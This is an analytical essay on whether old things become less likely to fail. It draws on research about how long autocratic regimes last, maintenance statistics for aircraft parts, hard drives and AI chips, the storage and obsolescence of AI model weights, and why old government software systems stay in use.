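A dictatorship has more than one age. A ruler may have held office for five years, in a regime that has lasted fifty, in a country that has never been democratic. The ruler's tenure, the regime and autocratic rule can end at different times. When gunmen killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. When the shah of Iran fled in 1979, clerics replaced the monarchy with a new regime, but Iran remained an autocracy.

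Geddes, Wright and Frantz separate these ages in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, using data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. The table gives their typical lengths and applies the distinction to Syria, where rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His father, Hafez, had seized power in 1970.

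| What we are timing | What ends it | Typical length | Syria in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler's tenure | Someone else takes over | About 7 years on average before removal | Ended after 24 years |
| The regime | Another group takes power, or the basic rules change | Median of 14 years | Ended after 54 years |
| Autocracy in the country | The country becomes democratic | Median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset | Did not end with Assad's fall |

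Confusing these ages can lead to false conclusions. Przeworski and his co-authors argued in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises don't destabilize dictatorships. But Geddes and colleagues point out that the book measured how long countries stayed autocratic, so it showed only that crises don't bring democracy. Its measure would not have counted a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another.

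### Whether older dictatorships are safer

The clearest evidence that risk falls with time concerns rulers. *Time and Power in Africa* (Bienen and van de Walle, 1989) found that the longer an African leader had ruled, the lower his risk of losing power. Time in office predicted this risk better than any other factor in the study, and the characteristics of leaders and countries made little difference. That is some evidence against sorting, although leaders may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as political skill.

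The evidence for regimes is weaker. Sanhueza (1999), in *The Hazard Rate of Political Regimes*, found that a regime's risk of ending rises at first and peaks around the fourth year, much like the liability of adolescence in organizations. This result covers all political regimes, not just autocracies. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, also describe young regimes as typically more fragile. Their data cover more than 1,900 democratic and autocratic regimes from 1789 to 2016. Their models allow risk to vary with a regime's age while controlling for income, growth, population and level of democracy, but their tables omit the estimates for age.

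Some of this early fragility comes from how researchers count regimes. For the same countries and years, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes and Djuve and colleagues count 925, because Djuve and colleagues treat smaller changes in the rules as the start of a new regime. They divide the shah's monarchy at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, so the regime that fell in 1979 was 25 years old by their count and 53 by that of Geddes and colleagues. They also count the ten weeks between the shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Including many such interim governments will make young regimes look fragile even if an established dictatorship is as likely to fall at five years old as at fifty.

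The choice of dataset matters throughout this field. In *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, Lueders and Lust (2017) compared measures of regime change built from 13 datasets and found extremely low agreement about when changes happened. When they used other measures to rerun the analyses in nine articles from leading journals, the findings often changed.

We therefore can't say whether an older autocracy is less likely to fall than a younger one of the same type and income. Differences in income probably distort the comparison less than differences in type. Income may explain why old democracies are safer, but Sanhueza found that rich autocracies were no safer than poor ones. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes in richer countries fell less often, but the link was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between countries.

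Differences between types of regime are a bigger problem, because sorting could easily make them look like an effect of age. In Geddes and colleagues' data, about 13% of military regimes fail each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. If a group started with equal numbers of each, sorting alone would lower its overall failure rate from 7.5% to about 3% a year within twenty years.

### Removing rivals

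A new dictator depends on generals and ministers who could overthrow him. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how the dictator can escape that dependence. He uses his position to take a little more power, for example by giving a relative command of the palace guard. His allies can stop him only by threatening a coup, which might fail and get them killed, so they may let a small step pass. Each step makes a coup harder. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while the allies' threat is still credible, and established once it no longer is.

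Suppose, for example, that a contested dictator faces a 10% yearly risk of a coup and has a 10% yearly chance of becoming established, after which the risk is 1%. Among dictators still in power, the average risk falls from 10% at the start to about 3% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. They all start with the same risk, so the decline begins with real strengthening, as some become established. Sorting then adds to it, because coups remove contested dictators faster than established ones.

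Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita conclude in *Political Life Cycles* that rulers also spend less on keeping their coalition loyal the longer they have been in power. Early on, supporters can't be sure of keeping their places. Fidel Castro took power in 1959 with 21 ministers, and two were out by the end of that year and four more in the next. Those who survive such reshuffles can expect years of rewards, so they need less persuading to stay. Long-serving rulers also provide fewer public goods, which could be dangerous later, since Sanhueza found that widespread discontent greatly raises an autocracy's risk of collapse.

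Removing rivals can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Uganda's Milton Obote purged southern officers and ministers in 1966, and five years later his army commander, Idi Amin, overthrew him. Coups account for 35% of authoritarian collapses since 1945, according to figures cited by the political scientist Paine. A dictator who controls his allies still faces a threat from the population, which Svolik (2012) treats as a separate problem.

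A ruler can also make himself safer at the expense of his regime. Geddes and colleagues call a dictatorship personalist if one man controls policy and appointments without a strong party or a unified army to restrain him. Such regimes seldom outlast their rulers. Of personalist leaders who lose power, 69% go into exile, go to prison or are killed, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Personalist leaders therefore have good reason to fight to stay in power, and more than 80% of their regimes' collapses involve force.

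### Parties that share power and settle succession

A ruling party can protect a regime by giving ambitious people a reason to wait. An official who expects promotion under the next leader has less to gain from a coup against the present one. But he has to believe the ruler will keep his promises. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that a dictator knows more than his allies about how much there is to share, and can understate it. Regular meetings of a party council or legislature make such cheating easier to detect, so fewer disputes end in rebellion.

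Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that regular multiparty elections can give the ruling party more bargaining power over the dictator. In Mexico, the ruling party replaced the president every six years for decades. General Manuel Ávila Camacho handed power to Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer from the same party, and the regime survived. The party's protection against the dictator can grow with time, because each orderly handover gives officials more reason to expect another.

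Elections also carry a risk for the regime. Knutsen and Nygård (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, found strong evidence that semi-democracies are less durable than either full democracies or full autocracies. After controlling for each regime's level of democracy, they found no robust difference in duration between military and single-party regimes. Djuve and colleagues estimate that between 1789 and 2014, the risk of breakdown was highest at about 0.3 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The odds there were roughly twice those at zero. A dictator who allows some competition may gain a stronger party but also give his opponents a way to organize.

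Party strength can decay too. Kim, Bernhard and Hicken (2022), in *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, studied 111 regimes in which opposition parties can compete, though on unfair terms. These regimes were more likely to become democratic when the ruling party lost seats while seats also shifted among the existing opposition parties. Shifts among the opposition may show that the ruling party can no longer keep its opponents divided and content with minor rewards. These election results are more direct evidence of a regime's condition than its age is.

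### Revolutionary origins

Regimes born in violent social revolution last unusually long. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. In their data, revolutionary regimes averaged nearly 40 years in power and others 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and lasting change*. In related research covering the same period, revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the yearly rate of others. The gap in average lifespans is smaller, probably because many revolutionary regimes were still in power when the data ended, so their full lifespans weren't recorded.

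Lachapelle and colleagues attribute this to the period just after the revolution, when new revolutionary governments tend to face severe military threats. To survive, these governments build disciplined parties and loyal security forces, and destroy rival centres of power such as the old army or church. Later leaders inherit a state with few places from which anyone could organize a coup or an opposition movement.

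On this account, a revolutionary regime gains most of its strength in its first years and may be no stronger at age forty than it was at age ten. A mixed group of dictatorships will still seem to become more durable with age, because the weaker ones tend to fall first.

Wealth doesn't explain the difference, since revolutionary origin is almost uncorrelated with income (−0.014) in the supplement to the same article. Its correlation with party rule is 0.345, which fits the argument that revolutions produce strong parties. Selection is harder to rule out, because a movement able to win a revolutionary war may already have had the discipline that later kept it in power.

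The People's Republic of China and East Germany, both communist states proclaimed within a week of each other in October 1949, illustrate the importance of origins. The Chinese party had won a civil war with its own army, while the East German party had come to power under Soviet occupation. Forty years later, both faced mass protests. The Chinese leadership used its army to crush them, and the East German regime collapsed. But a revolutionary origin doesn't make a regime permanent, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, 74 years after its revolution.

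### What can bring down an old regime

A change of ruler can undo some of the protection a regime has built up. The new leader hasn't yet removed rivals or learned whom to trust, so his own risk of losing power is high even if the regime is old. If a regime faced a 15% risk of falling in each year of succession and 2% in every other year, with one succession every twenty years, its average risk would be about 2.7% a year. Successions come at different ages in different regimes, so a chart of average risk by regime age could look nearly flat. Someone assessing a particular regime would learn more from the ruler's age and health than from the regime's age.

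Many regimes survive a leader's death. Syria's survived Hafez al-Assad's in 2000, and Iran's survived Ayatollah Khomeini's in 1989. In Djuve and colleagues' data, a leader's natural death is the least common cause of a regime's end. This ranking probably understates the risk, because a death can lead to a coup. When Bolivia's president René Barrientos died in 1969, his vice president succeeded him, but the head of the armed forces soon seized power. A researcher could reasonably classify that ending as a coup.

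An ageing ruler may be in danger even before he dies, because his promises of future rewards lose value as his supporters look to the next leader. But age could also protect him from rebellion. Magni Berton and Panel (2014), in *Elderhood and compliance*, argue that civil war becomes less likely as a dictator grows old, because his opponents can wait for him to die instead of fighting. Both effects could occur together. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* found few systematic studies of how leaders' health affects politics, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

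Losing a foreign patron can endanger many regimes at once, whatever their ages. Soviet backing had protected governments across Eastern Europe, and most of them fell within a few years of losing it, in a common-cause failure. Assad, too, had relied on Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels reached Damascus less than two weeks after launching their offensive.

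Hidden information can make such a collapse sudden. An officer who reports that his troops won't fight risks punishment, so he may report that they are loyal. Citizens hide their opposition for the same reason. The ruler may then learn how little support he has only when an attack or protest tests it. If he keeps removing people who bring bad news, his information may get worse the longer he rules. This is a plausible reason for risk to rise late in a ruler's tenure, but a fall that surprised everyone doesn't prove that false reports caused it.

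### Survivors as well as falls

In April 2019, Omar al-Bashir lost power in Sudan after 30 years, and Abdelaziz Bouteflika lost power in Algeria after 20. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig treat both as regime endings in *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* Bouteflika was 82 and had been seriously ill for years. An analyst who thinks Algeria's generals were the real ruling group could instead count his removal as a change of leader within a continuing regime.

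The fall of a long-lived dictatorship attracts attention even if old dictatorships are very stable. Suppose there are fifty of them, each with a 2% risk of falling in any year. On average, one will fall each year, and at least one will fall in nearly two-thirds of years. Yet each regime has an 82% chance of lasting another decade.

Even during waves of collapse, the share of regimes that survive varies widely. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988, and five of those regimes survived the crisis that followed and were still in power in 2014. In the Middle East and North Africa, about two-thirds of the autocracies that existed before the 2011 uprisings were still in power in 2014, although Syria's has fallen since.

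Age doesn't explain which regimes fell in the first years of the Arab Spring. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for 42 years, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia for 23. The four regimes that fell, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, were all republics, while most of the survivors were monarchies, several of them older than any of the four.

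## Wear, repair and replacement in machines and AI systems

Machines are easier to study than regimes because engineers can run thousands of nearly identical copies and take apart the ones that fail. The bathtub curve is the standard description of how machines age, and each of its three parts has a different cause.

The hazard rate starts high because some copies leave the factory with hidden defects, such as a badly soldered joint. It then falls because most of these copies fail early, leaving mostly sound ones. In the flat middle part, failures come mostly from accidents such as power surges, which hit old and new copies alike. The rate climbs at the end because the remaining copies are deteriorating through fatigue, corrosion or friction.

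According to Collins and Huzurbazar in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, critics have called the curve unrealistic, but many engineers treat it as a design goal and try to make the flat part cover as much of a machine's working life as possible.

### Aircraft parts

Airlines once assumed that all equipment eventually wears out, so they overhauled it on a fixed schedule. When United Airlines began to lengthen the time between overhauls, it plotted failure rates by age to check that reliability wasn't falling. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, sorted the results into six patterns, which the table combines into four.

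| Failure rate as the part ages | Share of part types |
|---|---|
| High, then flat, then a sharp rise (the full bathtub) | 4% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then a sharp rise | 2% |
| A slow rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Flat or nearly flat, sometimes after an early rise or fall | 89% |

The parts with a clear wear-out age were mostly simple ones, such as tires, brake pads and compressor blades. A complex part can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so no single age marks the start of wear-out. Scheduled overhauls often made complex parts less reliable because they brought back the high early failure rate of a new part.

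The 89% figure may include aircraft parts that would wear out without maintenance, because Nowlan and Heap measured age from the last overhaul or repair as well as from manufacture. A part that mechanics always overhauled before it wore out would show no wear-out in the records. The figure also counts every type of part equally, regardless of importance. The few types that wore out included the aircraft's structure, which is much harder to replace than a pump.

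### Hard drives

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published daily records of its hard drives since 2013. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) followed 504,624 of these drives and counted 31,881 failures, including drives that staff removed because the drives seemed likely to fail. The table gives failure rates calculated from their counts. A drive-year is one drive running for one year.

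| Age | Drive-years | Failures | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | 367 | 107 | 29% |
| 4 to 30 days | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2% |
| 3 months to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0% |
| 1 to 2 years | 413,511 | 5,458 | 1.3% |
| 3 to 4 years | 273,785 | 4,643 | 1.7% |
| 5 to 6 years | 140,262 | 3,224 | 2.3% |
| 6 to 7 years | 79,850 | 2,195 | 2.7% |
| 8 to 9 years | 34,432 | 632 | 1.8% |
| 9 to 10 years | 8,211 | 138 | 1.7% |
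| Over 10 years | 147 | 0 | too few to say |

The drives' failure rate follows a shallow bathtub curve up to about age seven, then falls. The fall could partly reflect sorting, because some drive models are far more reliable than others and the oldest drives tend to belong to the better models. But after allowing for differences between models, Amer and Long expected 883 failures at ages eight to nine, and only 632 occurred. The fall may also reflect improved conditions for drives of every age, since most eight-year-old drives appear late in the records.

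The age at which Backblaze's hard drives fail most often has risen over time. In the company's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, the failure rate peaks at 13.73% a year at three years and three months in the 2013 data, at 14.24% at seven years and nine months in the 2021 data, and at only 4.25% at ten years and three months in the 2025 data. Better drives explain some of this, but the company also changed which drives it bought and how it handled them. The 2013 fleet consisted of consumer drives, some of which staff had removed from external housings. The ten-year peak is also doubtful. At 4.25% a year, the 147 drive-years that Amer and Long recorded past age ten should have produced about six failures, but there were none. The two analyses measure age slightly differently, but the peak is probably based on very few drives.

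The rate at which a drive wears out is hard to estimate because conditions change while it ages. In one of Amer and Long's models, which has no yearly trend, doubling a drive's age raises its wear-out hazard by about 48%. In another, doubling the age raises the hazard by about 91%, but the failure rate of the whole fleet falls by 13% a year, which hides much of the wear. For one common 12-terabyte drive, the chance of lasting fifteen years is 61% under the first model and between 52% and 79% under the second, depending on the future yearly trend.

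If the 13% decline continued forever, the cumulative hazard would stay finite, and the same drive would have about a 74% chance of never failing. Amer and Long don't offer this as a forecast, and most of the decline happened before 2020. But it shows how easily extending a decade's trend can lead to a prediction of permanence, even for a device with moving parts.

### How replacement hides ageing

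A system can keep a steady failure rate even if all its parts wear out. Suppose a plant installs 1,000 pumps at once. A pump has a 10% chance of failing in its first year, 30% in its second, 60% in its third and 100% in its fourth. Mechanics replace each failed pump with a new one.

| Year of the plant's life | Pump failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 |
| 3 | 433 |
| 4 | 409 |
| 5 | 289 |
| 6 | 373 |
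| 8 | 351 |
| 10 | 367 |
| Long run | about 360 |

Failures surge in years three and four because the original pumps are all the same age. But the pumps fail at different times, so their replacements have different ages, and eventually the plant's mix of old and new pumps stops changing. After that, the plant has about as many failures in its fiftieth year as in its twentieth. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data centres in space. It notes that installing hardware all at once can cause a surge of repairs, and that replacing it in stages lowers the peak.

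With many parts, the timing of failures also becomes memoryless. Palm published the first proof in 1943, for calls reaching a telephone exchange from many subscribers. Khinchin gave a more rigorous one, and Drenick proved a version for complex equipment in 1960. If part i has an average life of 1/λᵢ, the system's failures approach a constant rate

Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ,

and the chance of getting through the next period t without a failure is e^(−Λt), however old the system is. The plant has about one failure a day, so its chance of a day without any is about 37%.

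The result holds under four main conditions:

- Parts fail independently of one another.
- No single part accounts for much of the total failure rate.
- Someone immediately replaces each failed part with one that is as good as new.
- The system has run long enough for the ages of its parts to mix.

In one of Collins and Huzurbazar's simulations, just ten parts were enough to come close to a constant rate. They also apply the result to nuclear power plants, which can have more than 40 miles of piping made up of thousands of sections.

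In this theory, a failure is an interruption that someone repairs, so a system with a constant failure rate can last indefinitely. Its actual lifespan depends on how long people can keep repairing it.

### When repairs stop working

The plant's owners couldn't tell from twenty years of steady failures that repairs were about to stop. If the pump's manufacturer closed and left them with 1,800 spares, the stock would last about five years. Every remaining pump would then fail within four years. A loss of skills is more gradual. As experienced mechanics retire, each repair takes longer and more repairs go wrong, so more pumps are out of service at any time.

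The ages of the parts may also never mix. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* points out that equipment often doesn't last long enough to reach the steady state. The owners of a plant that closes after five years would see mostly the early surge.

The most serious problem is common-cause failure, because parts no longer fail independently. Backblaze had 4,707 three-terabyte Seagate ST3000DM001 drives. In Amer and Long's data, those between one and two years old failed at a rate of 6 per 100 drive-years in the second quarter of 2013 and 61 per 100 in the third quarter of 2014. Something other than age had changed, but the records don't show what. Older drives were affected most, with those aged two to three failing at a rate of 178 per 100 drive-years. Age and shared shocks can thus reinforce each other. Some researchers think that states, similarly, become less able to withstand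 droughts and wars as they age.

### Redundancy

Keeping several copies of something protects it only if people notice and replace lost copies. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a century, the risk of losing the file depends heavily on how often the archivists check for lost copies and replace them.

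| Archivists check and replace lost copies | Chance of losing all three within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Every year | 0.01% |
| Every ten years | 0.9% |
| Never | 25% |

People can easily overlook the loss of a backup because everything still works without it. Nowlan and Heap therefore included checking for such hidden failures among the four basic maintenance tasks.

A single event could also destroy all three copies, such as a fire in the building that houses them. If the chance of such an event is 0.1% a year, it is a thousand times more likely than losing the three copies independently. Even with yearly checks, the chance of losing everything within a century then rises from 0.01% to about 9.5%. A fourth copy in the same building would barely change that figure, but a copy in another city could lower it a lot.

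Shared bad years are also dangerous, even if no single event destroys everything. Suppose each of three copies has a 0.5% chance of being lost in nine years out of ten and a 5.5% chance in the tenth. The average is 1%, but because the bad year affects all three copies, the average yearly chance of losing them all is about 17 times higher than if the risk were 1% every year.

Hard drives have good and bad years. When Amer and Long ignored this variation, the ranges that should have contained 95% of yearly failure counts contained only 44%. Allowing for it raised this to 92%. In their simulations of disk arrays, shared risks could greatly increase the chance of losing data. The real increase is unknown, because the records don't show how often drives in the same array fail together.

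### AI hardware

Large AI models run on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two clusters at Meta, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Each server holds eight GPUs, so a job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers. At the larger cluster's rate, such a job would have about 13 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours.

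Meta's training run for Llama 3 had a somewhat lower rate. It used 16,384 newer GPUs and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every half hour, which matches an estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

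Engineers save the model's state at regular intervals, often every hour, so that training can restart from the last saved version after these failures. Restarting a job can also interrupt others. One job in Meta's records failed and restarted 35 times, and the scheduler interrupted other jobs 548 times to make room for it.

The failure rate on Meta's larger cluster also varied over the year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. Causes included a driver bug and faulty network links on a few servers. A new health check also took servers out of use. Kokolis and colleagues note that new checks tend to raise the measured failure rate by revealing problems that were probably there already. Swings of this size would make a gradual effect of age hard to see.

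We know much less about how long each chip lasts. Tom's Hardware estimates from the Llama 3 figures that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, but it counts every interruption blamed on a GPU or its memory as a permanent failure, and many such errors clear after a restart. The figures also cover only 54 days, which is too short to show whether the failure rate rises with age.

*SSH-Net* (2026) uses a longer record from older hardware, with nearly seven years of data on 19,319 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. About 22% of them failed in one of two ways. A GPU's position in the machine affected how long it lasted, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so neighbouring GPUs may have shared some risks. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that researchers also believe older and newer batches failed differently.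 Pooling the batches could therefore create a false effect of age, as it did with Proschan's air conditioners.

Claims about how long the newest chips last conflict. The Tom's Hardware article reports that an unnamed Google architect expects them to last one to three years. But the blogger Sean Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Owners may replace chips for economic reasons long before the chips wear out. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports one investor's view that AI hardware can become worthless in as little as three years.

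All chips wear out, but a cluster can outlast its chips if its owners keep replacing them. That requires skilled staff, factories that still make compatible parts, and enough spare capacity to cover repairs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs over 855 days and reports that the average server was available 99.5% of the time. In its projections for larger systems, operators would need 5% to 20% more machines than the work itself requires.

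### Stored weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. Unlike a pump, they don't have to wear out, because people can copy them exactly. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one of Backblaze's 24-terabyte drives. When the drive gets old, its owner can copy the file to a new one. In the terms used for repairable systems, each copy resets the file's virtual age to zero.

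Copying works only if someone catches the errors. The usual tool is a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, which almost certainly changes if any of the data does. If a copy's checksum is wrong, the owner discards that copy and makes another from a good one. The links between GPUs that Cui and colleagues studied also use checksums, and resend data when one doesn't match. About a third of the jobs that had a link error still finished successfully.

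GPU memory also corrects single-bit errors automatically, and after a double-bit error it replaces the faulty row with a spare. These and related measures protected applications from about 71% of double-bit errors. But each bank of memory has a limited number of spare rows, and when they run out, the chip may need replacing. Repair also depends on monitoring. In one case, a memory fault persisted for 17 days because nobody noticed that the GPU needed a reset.

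With enough independent copies and regular checks, the risk of losing a model's weights to hardware failure can be close to zero. Most risks that affect all copies at once come from people, such as an owner who deletes them, goes bankrupt or loses the encryption key. A checksum shows only that a copy matches the reference file, so if someone replaces both the file and its recorded checksum, the system will spread the altered version. Like old computer programs, the weights are also useless without hardware and software that can run them.

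### Fit with a changing world

A model can become obsolete even if it is perfectly preserved. Amer and Long's study gives a measured example, a fixed bathtub formula that researchers have used to simulate storage systems. The formula described the drives of the mid-2010s fairly well, but drives have since improved and it describes current ones poorly. Over the test years, it predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

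The rule that older drives fail first does not hold every year. One way to test it is to pair a drive that failed within a year with one that survived and check which was older. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the 2019 drives, the rule was right in only 43% of these comparisons, because young drives were failing more often than old ones. In most later years, it was right in 57% to 66% of them.

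Retraining helps only if the new data captures what has changed. Amer and Long trained a new machine-learning model for each year's forecast, using each drive's age, model and similar information. Their forecasts scored 68% in 2018 but only 56% in 2021 by the same measure, and none of the single changes they tried explained the drop. A version that also used monthly readings of each drive's condition averaged 74%, though it predicted about 19% too many failures.

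A large language model may go out of date faster or slower than these small forecasting models. But its built-in knowledge also stops at the end of training, while laws, prices and software keep changing. Access to current documents can make up for some of this, as the monthly readings did for the drive forecasts. Its owner may still retire it when a newer model does the same work better or more cheaply.

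Exact copying can't prevent this kind of ageing, because it preserves the mismatch. Retraining can reduce the mismatch, but it produces different weights and may change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. An organization that retrains its model every year might have used AI for the same task for thirty years without ever having a model more than a year old. Whether that counts as one durable arrangement or thirty short ones depends on what people wanted to keep.

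## Why old software and digital standards stay in use

Programmers can copy software exactly, but they also keep changing it. Version-control systems record the date of every change, so researchers can measure how long each line of code lasts. In *Software evolution*, Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021) followed 290 million lines in 89 open-source projects that had at least ten years of history and were still in active development. They counted a line as dead when a programmer deleted it or changed anything in it except the spacing. By the end of the study, 207 million of those lines had died.

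In the typical project, half of all lines of code lasted less than 2.4 years. Weibull curves fitted to each project showed a falling hazard in all 89, with a median shape parameter (κ) of 0.52. In a project with that shape parameter and a median line lifespan of 2.4 years, about 36% of new lines would die in their first year, but only 7% of ten-year-old lines would die in the following year.

How long code lasts, like how long laws and companies last, depends on what counts as the end. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, recorded 32.5 million new lines in 120 projects. The median line lasts 1.3 years if moving or rewriting it counts as its end, and 3.0 years if only deletion counts. Spinellis and his colleagues counted rewriting as the end of a line, so part of the early risk in their data comes from editing.

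Sorting among the lines within each project probably explains some of the falling hazard. The researchers fitted each project separately, so differences between projects can't be the cause. Some lines are fragile from the start because they contain mistakes, which programmers tend to find early. Gurov could partly predict from a line's first day whether programmers would soon edit it. Excluding obvious cases, such as leftover debugging statements, programmers revised 49% of the riskiest 1% of a project's new lines within a year, compared with 21% of lines overall.

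The risk that a particular line of code will be changed or deleted can also fall as the line ages. A line may change while its author is still working on the feature it belongs to, and that risk drops when the author moves on. Later, other code comes to rely on the line, and programmers grow wary of changing something that works. Spinellis and colleagues found that the people who removed older lines had usually been on the project longer, which fits this explanation. Part of the link is automatic, though, because programmers who delete their own lines can't delete any written before they joined the project. Neither study shows how much each cause contributes.

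Programmers also tend to delete lines of code together. Of the 11 million deletions in Gurov's data, 45% happened when someone removed a whole file. A line's survival therefore depends heavily on whether its owners keep the larger program it belongs to.

### Why replacement gets harder

A payroll program may start out unconnected to other systems, but within a few years it may supply data to the pension system, the tax reports and the bank transfers. Anyone who replaces it then has to change or retest those too. The US tax agency's main file of individual taxpayers' accounts is connected to hundreds of its other applications, according to Government Executive (2026).

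Old programs also contain knowledge that exists nowhere else. An odd-looking line in the payroll program might carry out a 1987 union agreement that nobody remembers. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* notes that the documentation for software in older languages may be incomplete, its developers may have left, and important business rules may survive only in the code. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns in *Information Technology* (2025) that fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain systems written in COBOL, a business language that dates from around 1960.

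Repeated patching can make a program harder to change. In one of his laws of software evolution, the computer scientist Meir Lehman proposed that a program that serves a changing world grows more complex unless someone works to simplify it. In another, he proposed that the program's quality will seem to decline unless people keep adapting it.

The evidence for Lehman's laws is mixed. *PHP code smells in web apps* (2021) found that all the applications it studied became more complex, but it measured complexity by counting units of code, which is close to measuring size. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) examined the history of glibc, a library that most Linux programs use, and concluded that some of the laws may not hold there. Both laws described here make an exception for well-maintained software, so they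 describe the upkeep that old programs need better than they predict whether a particular program will decay.

These changes raise the switching cost, which is the cost of replacing an arrangement regardless of how good the replacement is. They also make an attempt to replace it more likely to fail. Suppose a modern system would save its owner U dollars a year, and an attempt to build it costs R dollars and succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the owner loses the money and keeps the old system. On average, the attempt pays for itself after R/(pU) years. The table gives invented figures for one system.

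| Age of the system | Yearly saving from a modern system | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $50 million | 90% | 11 |
| 30 | $15 million | $300 million | 70% | 29 |
| 50 | $30 million | $900 million | 50% | 60 |

Over forty years, the system becomes six times as wasteful, yet its owner has less and less financial reason to replace it. If owners respond to these costs, the system's hazard rate will fall as its quality declines. This is true duration dependence, but the system's long survival is not evidence of its merits. Managers' incentives also discourage replacement, since a manager who expects to stay for three years will see little of the savings but may be blamed for a failure.

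### Old federal systems

The GAO report lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernizing, chosen from 69 that agencies had nominated. The 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to operate and maintain. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses that agencies couldn't fix without modernizing. The software had often stayed in use through many generations of hardware. For example, one tax-processing system was 51 years old, but its oldest machine was six months old.

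Even so, such systems aren't permanent. In June 2019, GAO listed 65 systems in need of modernization. By February 2025, agencies said they had finished modernizing 28 of them and were working on another 34. That is about 10% of the remaining systems each year. The rate for all old federal systems may well be lower, because agencies had singled these out for modernization.

Of the ten systems that GAO considered most critical in 2019, agencies had modernized three of the six that were then under 40 years old and none of the four that were over 40. We would expect this pattern if switching costs rise with age, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven in that direction about one time in six.

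Agencies hesitate to replace old systems because past attempts have failed. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system and abandoned the first three attempts. The fourth began in 2017 and had reached five medical centres when the department paused it in April 2023, after complaints from clinicians and veterans. The department has since resumed the rollout, but in March 2025 GAO reported that users at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied.

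Even successful projects are slow to pay off. Once planned, air traffic control modernizations take more than 12 years on average. In December 2023, GAO found that agencies had realized only $14.8 million of the $756 million in savings expected from 24 projects financed by a federal modernization fund.

The Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) core taxpayer file, the Individual Master File, dates from the early 1960s. In 2023, GAO reported that the IRS had been working to replace it for well over a decade and had recently suspended two projects essential to that work. The agency also couldn't say what the total cost of its old systems was, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS not capturing the true cost of its legacy IT footprint* (2023). Without that figure, an owner can't tell when a replacement would pay for itself.

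By May 2024, the IRS had converted code from the master file into Java, a modern language, and was testing the new system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared the job to fixing a plane in flight because the agency has to update its systems whenever Congress changes tax law.

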